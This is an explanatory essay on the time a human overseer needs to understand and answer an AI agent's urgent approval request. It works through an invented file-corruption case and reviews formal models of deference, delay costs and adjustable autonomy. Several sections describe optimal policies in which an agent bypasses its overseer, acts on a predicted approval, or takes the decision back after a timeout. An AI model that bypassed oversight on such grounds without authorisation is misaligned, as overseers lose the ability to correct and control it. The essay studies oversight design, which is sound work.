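# How much time an overseer needs to answer an AI agent's urgent question

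## What an urgent question from an AI agent asks of a person

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, for example by editing files, sending messages, making purchases or changing server settings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a range of how much agents may do alone, from recommending an action, through taking reversible actions that a person approves, to changing things directly. Over most of that range, an agent will sometimes ask a person to decide before it acts. Such a question is a deference query, and the person who answers it is the overseer, or "mentor" in formal work on learning agents. The most familiar kind of deference query is the approval prompt, a message that asks a person to allow or refuse one specific action.

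Most questions that an AI agent refers to its overseer can wait. Others are urgent because the situation gets worse while the agent waits for an answer. The overseer may then not have enough time to understand the question, even if the agent reports honestly and the overseer is good at the job.

### A storage system with eight minutes to spare

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent runs a company's file storage, which keeps copies of every file on several machines and automatically passes a change in one copy to the others. One afternoon the agent finds that a growing number of files no longer match their checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents to reveal unexpected changes. The mismatches are spreading from machine to machine. They could be a sign of corruption, and if they are, the corruption will reach the last clean copy of the day's work in about eight minutes.

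The agent can let the system run, which does no harm if the alarm is false. It can freeze writes, which disrupts people's work because nobody can save anything until someone lifts the freeze. Or it can restore yesterday's backup, which replaces the damaged files with good ones but permanently erases the day's work that staff have saved since. The agent sends a message to the on-call engineer.

### Why the agent asks at all

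*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives three grounds for involving a person: the agent lacks the authority for a step, the contextual judgment to weigh it, or a clear idea of what its user intended. All three apply to the storage agent. For instance, nobody has told it whether the company would rather risk some files or stop work for an hour.

Missing context is probably the most important of these. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith point out that a model often cannot see the innocent explanation for something that looks suspicious, or tell whether other people are already dealing with it. It cannot always check a claim or consult a colleague, and a chain of plausible steps can lead it to a harmful conclusion. In the storage case, suppose that another team is moving the design department's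 folders to a new file format this afternoon and has forgotten to update the checksums. Every mismatch in those folders would then be harmless, and restoring the backup would destroy a day's work without fixing anything. The engineer would know this from hearing about the move in a meeting, but the agent has no record of it.

A wrong guess can also do damage. In a since-replaced version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that misreads a request and deletes all the files. It advised working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and asking about those. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent refers a decision to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the agent's spending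 limit. Restoring the backup is irreversible, so the agent asks however sure it is. A freeze is reversible, so the agent asks only if its estimate is below the threshold, for example 70 per cent against a threshold of 90.

Developers may come to rely less on such rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes models that use judgment where their instructions do not address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Better judgment should lead to fewer questions, but those that remain may well be the harder ones, which take longest to explain.

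### What the engineer lacks

Deferring makes sense because the engineer knows things that the agent does not. Deferring takes time because the agent has been reading the storage logs while the engineer has been working on something else. The inferential gap consists of the facts, concepts and reasoning steps that an overseer lacks but needs to judge the agent's question.

The term adapts "inferential distance", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, described in his October 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, now hosted on the discussion site LessWrong. The site's entry *Inferential Distance* defines it as the number of steps or concepts that one person must share with another before the point can get across. Yudkowsky argued that people systematically underestimate this number. In his account, humans evolved in small groups whose members shared nearly all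 their background knowledge, so they seldom had to explain a long chain of reasoning and still tend to give only the last step. This evolutionary explanation is conjecture and would not apply to a language model, but a message that gives only the last step leaves its reader without the earlier ones, whether a person or a model wrote it.

"Freeze writes before 14:08 to protect the third copy" is the conclusion of a chain of reasoning. To judge it, the engineer needs to know which files fail the check and in what order the failures appeared. An engineer, especially one new to this system, may also need to learn that automatic copying spreads damage as faithfully as it spreads changes. The next step is to follow the reasoning that the failures appear in the order in which the machines copy from one another, so copying is spreading them, and stopping writes would stop the spread. The engineer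 also has to see that a change of file format would produce the same pattern of failures.

### Adding up the minutes

The time required is how long the overseer needs to notice, read and understand the question, decide, and reply. The time available is how long the agent can wait before the harm from waiting outweighs the benefit of an answer. In the storage case, the agent can wait eight minutes, because by then the suspected corruption would have reached the last clean copy. When damage builds up gradually, the limit is less sharp and depends on how much harm each minute of waiting does.

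In the first case below, the agent sends a full explanation of 1,200 words, and in the second it sends one of 300 words. The figures are illustrative and in minutes.

| Part of the time required | 1,200 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the message | 2 | 2 |
| Reading it | 5 | 1¼ |
| Understanding it | 3 | ¾ |
| Deciding and replying | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 5 |

The long explanation takes three minutes more than the engineer has, and the short one leaves three minutes to spare. These times assume that the engineer reads 240 words a minute, though real speeds vary with the reader and the text, and that understanding time is proportional to the number of words. On those assumptions, the longest explanation that fits is 750 words. If understanding takes three minutes regardless of length, because the engineer has to reconstruct whatever the message leaves out, the limit falls to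 480 words.

Shortening the message does not help the person notice it sooner, and two minutes is an optimistic estimate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which one person runs several agents at once and is available only some of the time, so a question stays pending until that person gets to it. The delay also depends on how the message is sent. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, agents on long-running tasks notify a person by email or chat and resume on approval. This suits a task that can pause for an afternoon, but it could easily use up all eight of the engineer's minutes. In *Agent-Native Applications*, an agent's question goes first to an orchestrator, a coordinating program that decides whether it should reach a human at all.

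In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the agent can keep searching existing records while its question is pending, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The storage agent could spend eight minutes looking for a notice of a planned format change, but it will find nothing if nobody wrote one.

### A prompt reply that tells the agent nothing

Suppose the engineer's phone buzzes, the headline reads "Possible corruption, recommend freezing writes", and the engineer taps "approve" within forty seconds. The reply is in time, but it may not be useful.

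An answer is informed if it would have been different had the decisive facts been different. In the storage case, the decisive fact is where the mismatches are. If they are all in the design department's folders, the format change explains them and the system should keep running. If they are also appearing in the payroll files, the format change does not explain them, and a freeze is probably right. The engineer who tapped "approve" after reading only the headline would have done so in both cases, so the answer was uninformed. Even if the corruption is real and the freeze saves the company's files, the approval was correct only by luck. An approval log does not show this, because informed and uninformed approvals produce the same entry.

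The short explanation can fail in the same way. A 300-word message has room for the list of affected folders, but the agent has no particular reason to include it, because the list matters only to someone who knows about the format change, and the agent does not. Shortening the message saves the engineer six minutes, but the agent could leave out the one fact that would have changed the answer without recognizing its importance.

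According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is little more than a formality unless the reviewer has evidence, time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the result. The engineer has the authority and the means, but not the time. Zhu and Cai likewise warn that an available takeover button does not prove effective control.

### What to do when the time is too short

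When the time required exceeds the time available, there are still several ways to proceed, and each has its own way of going wrong.

The overseer can pre-authorise the agent's response to a class of urgent cases, deciding in advance and without time pressure. A month earlier, the engineer might have told the agent to freeze writes for up to half an hour whenever more than a thousand files fail their checks within ten minutes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one set of rules that blocks dangerous actions and another that lets low-risk actions through, so that only the remaining actions reach a person. The designers sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they could do. The risk is that a class defined in advance will sooner or later include a case that nobody had in mind.

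Under a deadline, escalation means passing the question to someone, or to another system, better placed to answer in time, though many designers use the word for any question that an agent refers upward. The risk is that the new recipient has to start understanding the problem from the beginning. If the engineer gives up after three minutes and calls the head of storage, five minutes remain, which is exactly enough for the short explanation and far too little for the long one. Some systems also stop the agent's work when it escalates. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that suspends its work and resumes only when the higher authority responds. If nobody responds, the agent stays suspended while the files go bad.

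A delay action does some harm but moves the deadline back. In the storage case, freezing writes is such an action, so it is both a possible answer to the question and a way to get time to answer it properly. If the freeze lasts even three minutes past the original deadline, the engineer can read all 1,200 words. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) raises a permanent version of this idea, in which designers reduce the speed or scope of a system's decisions to match what its human supervisors can manage. The risk of a freeze is that the whole company can't save its work and nobody uses the extra time because the message sits unread.

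Finally, the agent can stop waiting. The timeout is when it stops, and the default is what it does next: proceed with what it proposed, refuse to go on with it, or pause and leave things as they are. Someone has to choose the default without knowing the facts of each case, so it will sometimes be wrong.

### Why doing nothing may not be safe

Taking no action is often the cautious choice. Askell and Carlsmith recommend caution in novel or unclear situations, under the maxim "If in doubt, don't", and they describe complying with a request to pause as a "null action" that is rarely harmful. This seems right for most of an agent's work, since a half-written report, for example, is no worse the next morning.

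The storage system is different because it changes whether or not the agent acts. "Do nothing" could mean that the agent takes no action, so the copying continues and the mismatches spread. It could also mean that the files stay unchanged, which requires the agent to freeze writes. A designer who sets the default to "stay put" without specifying which meaning applies has chosen to let the system run. Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". They also compare the model to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through, since an incomplete action can do more harm than a finished one or none at all.

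A designer also cannot count on stopping the agent or undoing its actions afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. Suppose the agent's default is to proceed, and at the eighth minute it starts restoring the backup. At the eleventh minute the engineer finishes reading, remembers the format change and orders it to stop. By then some folders hold yesterday's files and others still hold today's, and today's work in the first group is lost.

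## Models of deference that leave out the time an answer takes

Formal models of deference describe when an agent should hand a decision to a person. Most of them treat the person's answer as immediate, so they don't account for the storage agent's eight minutes. The models still matter for the time problem because they show which questions remain once an agent has learned what it can by itself.

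### An agent that plans for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised learning agent that has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent starts with a large set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after any action. It gives every model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted events well gain weight.

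At each time step the agent ranks the models and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is. It calculates the expected reward of every possible plan under each of these models, and prefers the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest.

The storage case can illustrate this if treated as a single decision. The weights and rewards below are invented, and the remaining 3 per cent of the weight goes to other explanations.

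| World-model | Weight | Keep running | Freeze writes | Restore backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of file format | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Real corruption | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With β at 0.5, the shortlist contains only the format-change model, and the agent keeps the system running. With β at 0.95, it contains both models. The worst-case values are 0.1 for running, 0.6 for freezing and 0.1 for restoring, so the agent prefers to freeze.

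Before it acts, the agent decides whether to ask. It draws one world-model at random according to the weights, and one model of how the mentor behaves. It then calculates X, the reward it would expect if that mentor chose the actions in that world, and compares it with Y, the best worst-case reward it expects from acting itself, plus a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Suppose the agent draws the format change and a mentor who would leave the system running. X is then 0.9 and Y is 0.6, so the agent asks if Z is below 0.3. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, that happens 15 per cent of the time.

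Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove a limit on the risk that the agent causes an event that has never happened before, such as the first permanent loss of a day's files. The proof uses a world-model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. If this model is on the shortlist, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or asks. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the model's initial weight, which is 1 per cent when the initial weight is one in a thousand and β is 0.99999.

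This safety also means more questions. Raising β lengthens the shortlist, which can only lower Y, and a lower Y makes the agent more likely to ask. If every available plan has a worst case of zero, the agent must ask. This could easily happen in a new kind of emergency.

The mentor answers in the same time step as the question, so the world does not change in between. Each step has one action, followed by one observation and one reward, and if the agent asks, the mentor's choice becomes that step's action. A designer applying the model to the storage system would have to decide how long a step lasts. A one-minute step gives the engineer one minute to understand the problem. An eleven-minute step gives the engineer time to read the full explanation, but the agent can then act only once every eleven minutes, and the corruption reaches the last clean copy after eight.

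The theory could accommodate a slow mentor by treating the delay as part of the mentor's policy. The theorems still apply to a mentor who always acts on information eleven minutes old, but they would guarantee only that the agent eventually does as well as someone acting on information that old.

### Asking for help when a mistake is final

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without the enormous calculations that Bayesian agents need. In each round of their model, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. The payoff is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. A small average error is not good enough, because an agent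 that is 99.9 per cent safe in every round has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rounds.

The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life people learn whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, who shows what action they would take on the current input. Under an assumption called local generalization, an action that was right for one input is nearly as good for a similar input, and the possible loss grows with the distance between the two. The agent can therefore reuse the mentor's answers on similar inputs.

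Even so, Plaut and colleagues' first result is negative. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can become almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to choose an action in another. It has to guess in most sections, and although each wrong guess adds little risk, the risk compounds.

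The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophic risk. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm on familiar inputs. If the current input isn't close enough to any earlier question that received the answer the agent is about to act on, it asks the mentor. As the number of rounds grows, both the rate of asking and the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor fall to zero.

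*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions permanently close off options and nobody resets it. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while, as before, its rate of asking falls to zero. In each step, the agent sees the situation, decides whether to ask, sees the mentor's action if it asked, and only then acts. As in Cohen and Hutter's model, the answer takes no time.

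A falling rate of questions helps with the time an answer takes, because the overseer is interrupted less often and, if responsible for several agents, is less likely to be busy with one when another asks. But the fall can be very slow. In the 2025 paper, the bound on the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps would be about 32,000 questions if *n* is 1 and about 530,000 if *n* is 10. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as barely better than asking at a constant rate when *n* is large.

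The rate also does not distinguish between questions that can wait and questions that cannot. The 2025 algorithm asks some questions at random in familiar situations. The agent acts without using the answer and learns from it afterwards, so a reply an hour later would probably do little harm. The algorithm asks the rest because the situation is unfamiliar, and the agent uses those answers at once. The proof limits the harm from a mistake according to how far the situation is from one the agent has already asked about, so it guarantees little if the agent has to act alone in a very different situation. Even after millions of steps, a question of this second kind can arise with only eight minutes left to answer it. The engineer may have seen the problem elsewhere and find it routine. If it is new to the engineer too, the agent's long record of acting independently does not shorten the explanation.

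### When the agent knows what the person does not

Learning models like these leave out what the mentor needs to be told. So does an older line of work, which began with the Off-Switch Game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). In that game, an agent proposes an action, and a person can allow it or switch the agent off. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how good the action is, so the agent loses nothing by waiting for a rational person's decision.

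*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows, and lets each see only part of the situation. The agent can act, switch itself off or wait for the person, who then allows the action or stops it. In the paper's File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files, and the agent has code for the job. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

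| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits and cannot describe the code, a person with version 1.0 refuses because agreeing has an average payoff of −1, and a person with version 2.0 agrees because the average is +2. The expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the person makes the same choices when asked, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. This is the best the pair can do, so the agent should sometimes bypass the person even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

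If the agent could send a single word, "legacy" or "modern", the person could make the right choice in all four cases, for an expected payoff of 2, and the agent could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers.

They prove that a partial message can make the agent less likely to wait, and that allowing one extra message can turn an agent that always waits into one that almost never does. This can happen because more communication makes new combinations of outcomes possible, and the best of these may require the agent to act alone in some cases.

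The following numbers, invented for the storage case, show the effect. The agent knows which folders contain mismatches, and the engineer knows who is changing file formats. All twelve combinations are equally likely. The payoffs are for freezing writes, and not freezing is worth 0.

| What the engineer knows | Mismatches in both departments | In design only | In payroll only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is changing formats | +4 | +4 | +4 |
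| Design is changing formats | +4 | −5 | +4 |
| Payroll is changing formats | +4 | +4 | −5 |
| Both are, and most staff are away | −3 | −3 | −3 |

If the agent can only ask "May I freeze writes?", its best plan is always to ask. The engineer agrees in the first three rows and refuses in the fourth, for an average payoff of 1.5. If the agent can attach one of two labels to its question, its best plan is to freeze without asking when both departments have mismatches, and otherwise to ask with the label "design" or "payroll". This averages about 2.08. Always asking would average at most 2, because one label would have to cover two patterns. With three labels the agent can describe every pattern, and always asking is best again, at about 2.33. The agent defers less with two labels than with the bare question or three labels, because it saves the two labels for the cases where the engineer's knowledge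 matters most.

Garber and colleagues do not discuss deadlines, but a short deadline can be read as a limit on message length, since an engineer with eight minutes can take in only so many words. On this interpretation, their result implies that giving the overseer slightly more time, or a slightly better summary, may lead an optimal agent to leave fewer decisions to the overseer until the message is long enough to cover everything relevant.

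The agent has no reason to hurry in this game, because an action has the same payoff whether the agent takes it at once or waits for permission, and the game lasts a single round. Garber and colleagues state that they assume no penalty for human feedback, unlike models in which waiting is penalized.

### Acting on a predicted answer

Another approach removes the wait. In *Abstract approval-direction*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an agent should choose the action its operator would consider good "upon reflection". The operator does not have to reflect, because the agent needs only to predict the result.

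In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano turns this into a procedure, partly because human responses are slow. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a coin that rarely comes up heads, for example 0.001 per cent of the time. It consults a person only on heads, and the reply may come long after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if it came up heads. At that rate, an agent making a thousand decisions a day would consult someone about once every hundred days. These consultations give the predictor something real to predict, supply it with data and keep the overseer in practice.

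The storage agent could therefore predict within seconds what the engineer would say after reading all 1,200 words and thinking for an hour. The inferential gap would no longer delay the answer, since nobody would have to close it before the deadline.

One objection is that an agent acting on a predicted "yes" does not have permission. It has made the decision itself, and the engineer may learn of it only afterwards. A contributor to a discussion on Arbital also argues that, in some critical new case, a person's actual objections may differ from those a good model of that person would predict, and that this possibility is the reason to keep people involved.

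The same contributor gives an example in which every prediction is reasonable but the overall result is wrong. A person checks a plan from ten angles, with a 20 per cent chance of catching a flaw on each check. If the checks are independent, the person catches the flaw about 89 per cent of the time. A predictor that gives the most likely answer for each check predicts ten misses. The contributor thinks this exact case is unlikely, because the checks that real people miss tend to be correlated.

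Christiano accepts that prediction errors will happen, but argues that the fair comparison is with the answer a person would really have given, which may be hasty or emotional. The predicted person can take as long as necessary. He proposes testing this by recording the circumstances of past decisions, letting people deliberate on them at length, and checking whether the AI or a person answering on the spot better predicts their conclusion. If the AI does better, he argues, the objection to automated decisions becomes much weaker. An overseer could also authorise the whole procedure in advance, at least for some kinds of decision.

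This reply is strong when the live answer would only be the engineer tapping "approve" after forty seconds. It is weaker when the overseer knows something the agent cannot work out. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can deduce everything the person has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it never needs to wait. The agent in the storage case cannot do this, because the engineer heard about the format change in a meeting. An hour of imagined reflection would not tell the agent what was said there. At best it can estimate how likely such a meeting was and predict an answer that averages over the possibilities.

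The agent could still act on the prediction while it waits for the real answer. That is reasonable if the predicted answer is a freeze, which the engineer can lift later, but much riskier if it is to restore the backup, which nobody can undo.

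## Models that put a price on delay

Whether an agent should act on its own guess or wait for an answer depends on how much is lost by waiting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes the decision to ask in the middle of a task as a value-of-information problem, in which the agent weighs a reduction in its uncertainty against an interruption and a delay. A designer who quantifies the loss from delay can compare a thorough late answer with a rough early one, and both with the agent acting alone.

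### Reading time as a cost

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013), which reports work from 1995, sets out a way to calculate when a person under time pressure should see less information. Its example is the Space Shuttle. Flight engineers in Houston monitored the Shuttle's thrusters through sensor readings such as tank pressures, temperatures and voltages. If a reading looked wrong during an important engine burn, an engineer had to decide whether to continue the burn, halt it, or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. Halting too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean or miss a key opportunity for re-entry. The engineer could not wait long to decide, because the risk of an explosion grew the longer a burn continued after a propellant failure.

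The engineers' screens made a quick decision harder. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, described a cluttered main display and a second screen that showed trends as a large table of numbers. Their prototype replacement listed the possible faults twice, once by probability and once by probability multiplied by the cost of delay. The second list puts a fault with a 10 per cent chance and a delay cost of 50 above one with a 60 per cent chance and a delay cost of 5.

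The computer already had every reading, so displaying one more was free, but the engineer needed time to read it. Horvitz and Barry's measure, the net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI), subtracts one decision's value from another's:

NEVRI = U(best action after reading the basic display and an extra item, taken at the later time) − U(best action after reading the basic display alone, taken at the earlier time)

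Here U is expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The calculation assumes an ideal expert who chooses each action knowing only what is on the display. It scores both actions using probabilities based on all the data, including readings the expert has not seen. If the extra item would not change the expert's action, it is worth nothing, and the time spent reading it is wasted. The definition of an informed answer uses the same test.

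In the storage case, the harm so far came all at once, when the corruption reached the last clean copy at the eighth minute. Suppose instead that each minute before someone decides whether to keep the system running or restore the backup costs $1,000, and that a wrong decision costs $100,000. Suppose also that the engineer decides correctly 90 per cent of the time after five minutes with the 300-word explanation, and 97 per cent of the time after 11 minutes with the 1,200-word one. These figures are invented, like the others in this example.

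If harm builds up at $1,000 a minute, the six minutes needed to read the extra 900 words cost $6,000. The extra words prevent a wrong decision seven times in a hundred, which is worth $7,000, so the long explanation is better by $1,000. At $3,000 a minute, the six minutes cost $18,000, and the short explanation is better by $11,000. The two explanations are equally good at about $1,170 a minute. To be worthwhile, each further minute of reading must raise the chance of a correct decision by at least one percentage point at $1,000 a minute, and by at least three at $3,000 a minute.

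A sharp deadline is harsher than a steady penalty for delay, because no gain in accuracy makes up for an explanation that can't be read before the deadline.

Horvitz and Barry also suggested a use of their measure that needs no estimate of reading time. The computer looks for the smallest set of readings that would lead the expert to the same action as the full data. This would keep messages short, but the computer's own model would determine both the best action and the evidence for it. The storage agent does not know about the format change, so it would give the list of affected folders a value of zero and leave it out of the message. Horvitz and Barry knew that a diagnostic model could be incomplete, and they wanted later systems to detect when a person probably had a deeper insight than the computer.

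### A reader who is not an expert

Horvitz and Barry's second measure, the expected value of displayed information, allows for readers who, unlike the ideal expert, may draw the wrong conclusion from the screen. It weights the utility of each possible action by the probability that a particular reader would take it after seeing the display, instead of assuming the reader takes the best one. Extra information can then have a negative value even if reading it takes no time, because it may lead a confused reader to the wrong action.

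To estimate these probabilities, the designer needs a model of how the reader thinks. Horvitz and Barry asked trainers of propulsion engineers to build one. The trainers found it easiest to start with the expert's diagnostic model and delete the distinctions and connections that a trainee would not yet make. Predicting what trainees would do with their beliefs was harder, since people do not always choose the action their beliefs favour. Horvitz and Barry tried assuming that trainees always pick the option that looks best to them, and also tried assuming that they are only more likely to pick it. Because modelling the reader takes extra work, they recommended the second measure mainly for training, and the first measure for live missions, where only experts made the decisions.

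An AI agent can't choose who is on call, so it may have to use the second measure live. If the on-call engineer is new, the 900 extra words might raise the chance of a correct decision by only three points, because much of the explanation depends on concepts the engineer has not learned. The extra words would then be worth $3,000 and cost $6,000 in waiting, so the engineer with the larger inferential gap should get the shorter message. The longer message would be better if it taught the missing concepts quickly enough to raise accuracy by more than six points.

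### Taking the decision back

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; work dating from 2002) models an agent whose overseer may not reply. The agent can ask, postpone, ask again and finally act alone, and the paper calls such a sequence a transfer-of-control strategy. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed the model after an office assistant they had built handled unanswered questions badly.

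The model has four elements. The first is the expected quality of a decision made at time t, written q(t) for the overseer and a(t) for the agent, which reflects both how often the decision is wrong and how much harm the mistakes do. The second is the distribution of response times, p(t), which gives the likelihood of a reply at each moment. The third is the wait cost W(t), the total harm from having no decision until time t. The fourth is a delay action, which has a cost c and moves the clock back by v minutes. For example, an agent that postpones a meeting by 15 minutes puts everyone back in the position they were in 15 minutes earlier.

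If the agent asks at the start and acts alone at time T unless someone has replied, its expected utility is:

EU(ask, then act) = ∫(0 to T) p(t) × (q(t) − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (a(T) − W(T))

The integral covers every reply that arrives before the timeout, and S(T) is the probability that none does. In the storage case, if the agent is right 80 per cent of the time, acting alone at once has an expected loss of $20,000. If the engineer either replies to the short message at minute five or never sees it, the expected loss from asking is $15,000 with a reply and $25,000 without one, because the agent then waits five minutes before deciding alone. Asking is therefore better than acting at once only if the chance of a reply is more than one half.

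With a delay action at time d, the expected utility has three parts:

EU(ask, delay, ask again, act) = ∫(0 to d) p(t) × (q(t) − W(t)) dt + ∫(d to T) p(t) × (q(t) − c − X(t)) dt + S(T) × (a(T) − c − X(T))

where X(t) = W(d) + W(t − v) − W(d − v). This is the harm that built up before the delay, plus the harm that builds up afterwards on a clock set back by v minutes.

With steady harm of $1,000 a minute, X(t) equals W(t), so the delay action has a cost but no benefit. Setting the clock back helps only if the harm accelerates or there is a deadline to move. Suppose the total harm starts at $100 and doubles every minute. After 11 minutes it would reach $204,800, but a five-minute delay taken at minute five would reduce that to $9,500, because the harm would return to its slow early growth. A freeze on writes instead lowers the rate at which harm builds up, so a designer would model it with a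 lower rate rather than a shifted clock.

Scerri and colleagues conclude from the model that an agent should take the decision back when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of getting the overseer's decision instead of its own. If the harm does not accelerate and a reply is equally likely in every minute, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely, because its situation is the same in every minute. A timeout is therefore justified only if something changes over time. The harm may accelerate, or a reply may become less likely because the silence suggests that the engineer has not seen the message.

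A delay action is most valuable when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. If it is very low, the extra time goes unused, and if it is very high, the answer would have come soon anyway. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of delays is always best. In practice, repeated delays tend to do more harm each time, since people who accept one postponement of a meeting are more annoyed by the third.

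More than twenty years later, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, propose using transfer-of-control models for today's agents. They say the models would have to account for uncertainty about what a tool will do, whether an action is reversible, whether a person is available and what the agent has permission to do. Permission matters a great deal in the storage case.

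### The cost of each choice in the storage case

In the table below, the engineer always replies, and an agent that acts alone does so immediately. A freeze costs $2,000 and cuts the rate of harm by 90%. Each figure is an expected loss, the sum of the harm done while waiting, the chance of a wrong decision times $100,000, and the cost of any freeze.

| Strategy | Harm of $1,000 a minute | Harm of $3,000 a minute |
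|---|---|---|
| Act alone | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Ask with 1,200 words | $14,000 | $36,000 |
| Ask with 300 words | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Freeze, then ask with 1,200 words | $6,100 | $8,300 |
| Freeze, then ask with 300 words | $12,500 | $13,500 |

Without a freeze, the ranking of the options reverses when harm builds up faster. At $1,000 a minute, asking with the full explanation is best and acting alone is worst, but at $3,000 a minute, acting alone is best and the full explanation is by far the worst. The engineer's greater accuracy is still worth $17,000, but the cost of waiting for it rises from $11,000 to $33,000. Between about $1,170 and $2,000 a minute, the short explanation is best.

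A freeze changes the result because it makes each minute the engineer takes less costly without changing the value of a correct decision. Waiting 11 minutes costs $1,100 or $3,300, and the best strategy in both columns is to freeze and then ask in full. The short explanation would be better than the full one only if the harm without a freeze exceeded about $11,700 a minute. Asking would be better than acting alone until that harm reached $16,000 a minute, compared with $2,000 if the agent couldn't freeze.

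This depends on the freeze being cheap. If it cost $2,000 for every minute that staff could not save their work, 11 minutes would cost $22,000, and acting alone would be better. The agent also needs permission in advance. If it has to ask the engineer for permission to freeze, and a reply takes five minutes at $3,000 a minute, the expected loss rises from $8,300 to $23,300, which is again worse than acting alone.

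### Other work and other agents

The storage agent has one question and nothing else to do. The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, published in October 2026, also covers agents that have other work. It assigns a penalty to each period a task remains unfinished, each search of the records, each interruption of the person and each answer.

Searching becomes less promising with every failure. If the missing fact is in the records with probability 0.6, and one search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search succeeds with probability 0.3. After four failures, the chance that the fifth search succeeds is only about 0.04, since the fact is probably not there. An agent with nothing else to do should search until it reaches a certain number of failures, and then ask. Once its question is pending, it should continue to search while the person is unavailable, as long as:

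chance that the next search succeeds × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search

In the paper's example, delay costs 1 per period, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. An agent that has asked should stop searching after five failures. If interrupting the person costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it costs 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it costs 8, after three. Only the ratios between the costs matter, so when the cost of delay is high enough relative to the other costs, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits.

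An agent with other work should often ask earlier than an idle one, because searching takes time away from that work, whereas the person's answer can arrive while the agent gets on with it. In one example, delay, an interruption and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, the person is available half the time, and a single search has an even chance of finding the fact. The idle agent searches first and ends up needing the person's answer half the time, while an agent with one unit of other work asks at once and needs an answer three-quarters of the time. In the paper's wider tests, an additional unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the person in at least 88 per cent of settings.

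The storage agent could apply this by sending its question at the first sign of trouble and using the wait to find out which folders are affected, check which copies are clean and prepare a restore. The engineer would then read the question while the agent works. The drawback, which is not included in the model, is that an early question contains less evidence, so the engineer may also have to read an update.

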